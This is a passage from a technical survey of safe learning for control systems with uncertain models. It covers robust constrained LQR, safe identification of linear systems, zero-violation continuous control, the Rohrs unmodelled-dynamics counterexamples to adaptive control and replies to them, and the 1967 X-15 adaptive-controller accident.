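The full method covers plants with several variables and noisy sensors that measure only part of the state. The designer supplies a rough estimate of how the plant responds to inputs, with a bound on its error. Optimisation is then used to try to find a policy that satisfies the constraints over a fixed number of steps for every plant within that bound.

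This caution can raise the control cost. In one simulation, the output had to stay within 5.5 of zero for eleven steps. With a model error of up to 0.01, the robust policy's cost was about four times that of the best policy for the exact model. In another simulation, the guarantee of near-optimal cost held for errors below 0.115 and no longer applied above 0.118, although the method can still find a safe policy beyond that point.

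Predicting over long horizons is harder for unstable plants because model errors compound. If the true growth factor is 1.2 and the model uses 1.21, the prediction from x = 1 is off by about 0.5 after 10 steps and by about 4,700 after 50.

The approach builds on Dean and colleagues' *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), which assumes that the sensors measure the whole state. Their learner improves its policy only after it has finished collecting data. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) proposes an algorithm that improves the policy during a single run and still guarantees that the constraints hold.

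### Choosing measurements one at a time

Safe learning may be possible even when no single gain stabilises every candidate, because the learner can change its gain after a measurement. Suppose b lies between 0.2 and 1.8, disturbances are at most 0.1, and the state is 1. If the learner applies an input of −1, the next state lies between −0.8 and 1.2 for every candidate. If the next state is 0.2, b must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and any gain between −1.75 and −0.375 stabilises the remaining candidates. For every other possible next state, some single gain also stabilises all the candidates that remain.

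Not knowing the sign of b is a bigger problem. If its magnitude is between 0.5 and 1.5, a test input of 0.5 reveals the sign, but the state may reach 2.15, which could already be unsafe.

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general procedure in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*. The learner knows linear limits on the entries of A and can start the plant from any state. Every matrix that fits these limits and the measurements so far is a candidate for A. A starting state is safe if the next state would stay within the safety limits under every candidate. The learner repeatedly picks a safe starting state, observes the next state, and discards the candidates that disagree with it. Without noise, the procedure either identifies A within n measurements, where n is the number of state variables, or proves that no sequence of safe measurements can.

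One of their examples has two variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A are known to lie between 1 and 2, and the off-diagonal entries between 0 and 1. With every entry at its maximum, A takes (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is the only safe start. On the true plant, (1, 1) leads to (1, 2), which determines the first row of A and the sum of the entries in the second row. A start at (1.5, 1) is now safe, and the measurement from there determines the rest of A. A learner that had to choose all its starts in advance could use only (1, 1) and would never identify the plant.

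The procedure also identified 100 random plants with four variables, using four measurements for each. No entry of A was larger than 4 and the safe set extended to 1 in every direction, so any start within 1/16 of zero was safe for one step. Success was therefore certain, because without noise such small starts are as informative as large ones. On a real machine, sensor noise could hide the result.

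One-step safety also relies on resets, because the plant may be about to leave the safe set when the measurement ends. For a run that never ends, Ahmadi and colleagues assume that every candidate system is stable. One trajectory is then generally enough, but an unstable plant would first need a policy that stabilises every candidate system.

### Safety from a very short history

In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) ask how little information a learner needs to keep a plant safe at every moment. The plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and the learner does not know f. They prove that knowing only the current state is not enough, even if the learner also knows g exactly, because at the edge of the safe set f may push the state outwards faster than the chosen input u pushes it back.

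However, a history of any length is enough. Suppose the state must stay below 10, and each unit of input changes the state's rate by between 0.5 and 1.5 per second. Near the limit, the state is rising at 3 per second with zero input. This zero-input rate, f, cannot jump, so it will still be about 3 a moment later. Lowering the input by 8 changes the rate by between −4 and −12, so the state now falls at between 1 and 9 per second. Away from the limit, any policy may act, including an untrained neural network.

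In simulation, this rule kept an unstable one-variable plant safe from the start, while five other adaptive methods needed more data before they could act safely. When combined with REINFORCE on a four-variable vehicle model, the rule prevented all violations, and REINFORCE learned about as fast as it did without the rule.

The rule needs no stabilising first policy, but the designer must know which direction each input pushes and the limits on its strength, and there must be at least as many independent inputs as state variables. Aircraft pitch does not qualify, because it has two state variables, angle and rate, but only one input, the elevator. The proof also assumes continuous control without noise. If each reading can be wrong by 0.001 and readings are a millisecond apart, the rate calculated from two consecutive readings can be wrong by 2 per second. Ray and colleagues leave noise and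 discrete time to future work.

### What each approach assumes

The table compares typical methods from the five approaches.

| Approach | Needed in advance | Guarantee | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from a known policy | A stabilising gain, and for some methods a good first model | Every later gain is stabilising, if updates are small or accurate enough | The first step |
| Learn to stabilise on the running plant | Limits on the plant, such as the sizes of A and B | A stabilising gain, usually with high probability | The end of a first phase in which the state may grow exponentially |
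| Find the first policy elsewhere | A simulator, resets or recorded data | A gain that stabilises the simulated or recorded plant | The transfer to the real plant, if the two are similar enough |
| Certify each step | A policy that is safe somewhere, and limits on the model error | The plant stays in the safe set, or the expected cost stays within a budget, with a chosen probability | The first step |
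| Search only stabilising policies | A stable or already stabilised plant, and for most methods a model with a limited error | The closed loop is stable for every parameter value | The first step, before any training |

All three approaches whose guarantees hold from the first step need a working policy or a stable plant. If the designer knows only a range of possible plants, robust design can supply that policy, as long as the range is narrow enough for one policy to work across it. A wider range is more likely to include the real plant, but it restricts exploration more, and there may be no policy that is safe across all of it.

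### When no candidate matches the plant

If the real plant lies outside the assumed range, the guarantee no longer applies. In the scalar example, K = −1.2 stabilizes the system for values of b from 0.5 to 1.5. If a is 1.3 and b is really 0.2, the state grows by 6% per step.

The model can also have the wrong structure. Suppose a = 1.2 and b = 1, both within the assumed ranges, but each input takes effect one step late. In the model, K = −1.2 brings the state to zero in one step. On the real plant, the same gain makes the state oscillate and grow by about 10% per step. A gain of −0.8 would stabilise both the model and the real plant, but the model gives no reason to prefer it.

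*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein, 1985) showed that the leading adaptive controllers of the time were vulnerable to such errors. These controllers adjust their gains during operation so that the plant behaves like a reference model chosen by the designer. By the end of the 1970s, several had been proved stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output. Real plants always have some fast dynamics that the model leaves out, so this number is never known exactly.

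In their main example, the controller assumed a plant with one variable:

dy/dt = −y + 2u

The simulated plant was stable without control. It had a well-damped lag that was missing from the model and died out about 15 times as fast as the main dynamics. The controller applied u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the reference that the output y should follow, and adjusted both gains continuously. In the model, every k_y below 0.5 stabilises the closed loop. With the lag included, the closed loop is also unstable when k_y is below about −17.

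In one simulation, the reference was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 acted on the output. The rule for adjusting the feedback gain then reduces to

dk_y/dt = −y²

where y is the measured output. The disturbance keeps y away from zero, so k_y can only fall. This looks like an improvement for a long time, because a stronger gain reduces the error. At the starting gain of −0.65, y settles at about 1.3, and near −17 it would be only 0.09. By this rule, k_y reaches −17 after about 13 minutes, and the closed loop becomes unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure.

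Other simulations failed for a different reason. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the lag delays the response by half a cycle, so the adaptation amplifies the error it should remove. A sine wave at that frequency destabilised the plant, whether it was part of the reference or a disturbance. At 8 radians per second, a sine wave in the reference did no harm, but one in the disturbance again made the gain drift until the loop became unstable.

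Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded in an earlier report with the same title that these algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The 1985 paper's milder conclusion is that the algorithms are acceptable where stable control is guaranteed in some other way, for example by switching to a known backup controller.

### Replies from adaptive control

Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, replied in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. In his view, the problem was uninformative data. With a constant reference, the output of the example plant settles at the right value for any pair of gains that satisfies

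k_r = 0.5 − k_y

The gain pairs (1.5, −1) and (10.5, −10) fit the data equally well, so even a small disturbance can move the gains along the line through them. Åström's rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", and he recommended a reference that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains. If the designer cannot choose the reference, the controller can add a test signal or stop adapting while the data are poor.

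Rohrs and colleagues agreed that a suitable test signal helps, but warned that it must be strong enough at low frequencies to outweigh the disturbances, and that the tolerable model error may still be very small. The dither in Relearn LQR also keeps the data informative, but its proof assumes a plant with no disturbances or unmodeled dynamics.

Another remedy is to limit the gains. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use projection, which stops an adapted parameter at a preset boundary. They prove that this makes the controller robust to unmodelled dynamics on linear plants with measurable states. In the drift example, a lower limit of −5 on k_y would keep the loop stable and leave a steady output of about 0.27. But the designer has to know that −5 is safe on the real plant, including the dynamics the model leaves out.

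A separate supervisor can also overrule the adaptive controller. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues describe one in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. The adaptive law produces a candidate controller, and the overlay accepts or rejects it based on how it performed when last used. An untried controller must therefore run on the plant before the overlay can evaluate it.

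After the Rohrs example, researchers first modified the algorithms to keep the system bounded under bounded disturbances, and later developed adaptive controllers with guaranteed robustness margins, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021).

### The X-15 accident

In 1967, the third X-15, a crewed rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight. It had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the controller needs high gains at high altitude and lower ones in denser air. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

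On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took this aircraft on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*:

- One minute after launch, electrical arcing in an experiment on the wing began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system. The disturbance lasted almost three minutes.
- Adams reported warning lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading as it passed 260,000 feet.
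- Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported a spin.
- About half a minute later, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive.
- Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 began to oscillate. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second.
- The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later. Adams was killed.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues conclude that an electrical disturbance set off the accident and that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They believe the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*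 (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses flight data and simulations of the controller to trace how electrical, control and instrument failures combined.

The MH-96 adjusted gains by a fixed rule and did not explore, so the accident is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, though it is better evidence about fallbacks. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. But this safeguard depended on a pilot whose workload was already extremely high. A backup policy that takes over automatically avoids that problem, provided its own sensors and power supply still work.

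Adaptive flight control continued after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, uses concepts from the X-15's controller.

### Recent tests on hardware

Three hardware experiments from 2025 and 2026 began with imperfect knowledge of the machine. Fujinami and colleagues used a pendulum, while Vignola and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues used race cars. In the first two experiments, policies that relied on a single best estimate did worse, which supports designing for a range of plants. However, the errors were moderate, and a small car can hit a tyre or a laboratory pendulum can fall without much damage. None of the experiments included a failure like the X-15's electrical fault.

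Aircraft allow far less room for error. In *Safely Learn to Fly Aircraft from Human*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) derive their initial stall-recovery policy from human pilot data, so the learner has a workable policy before it flies the aircraft. They tested the method in a flight simulator, which can reveal a poor policy but not an error in its own model of the stall.
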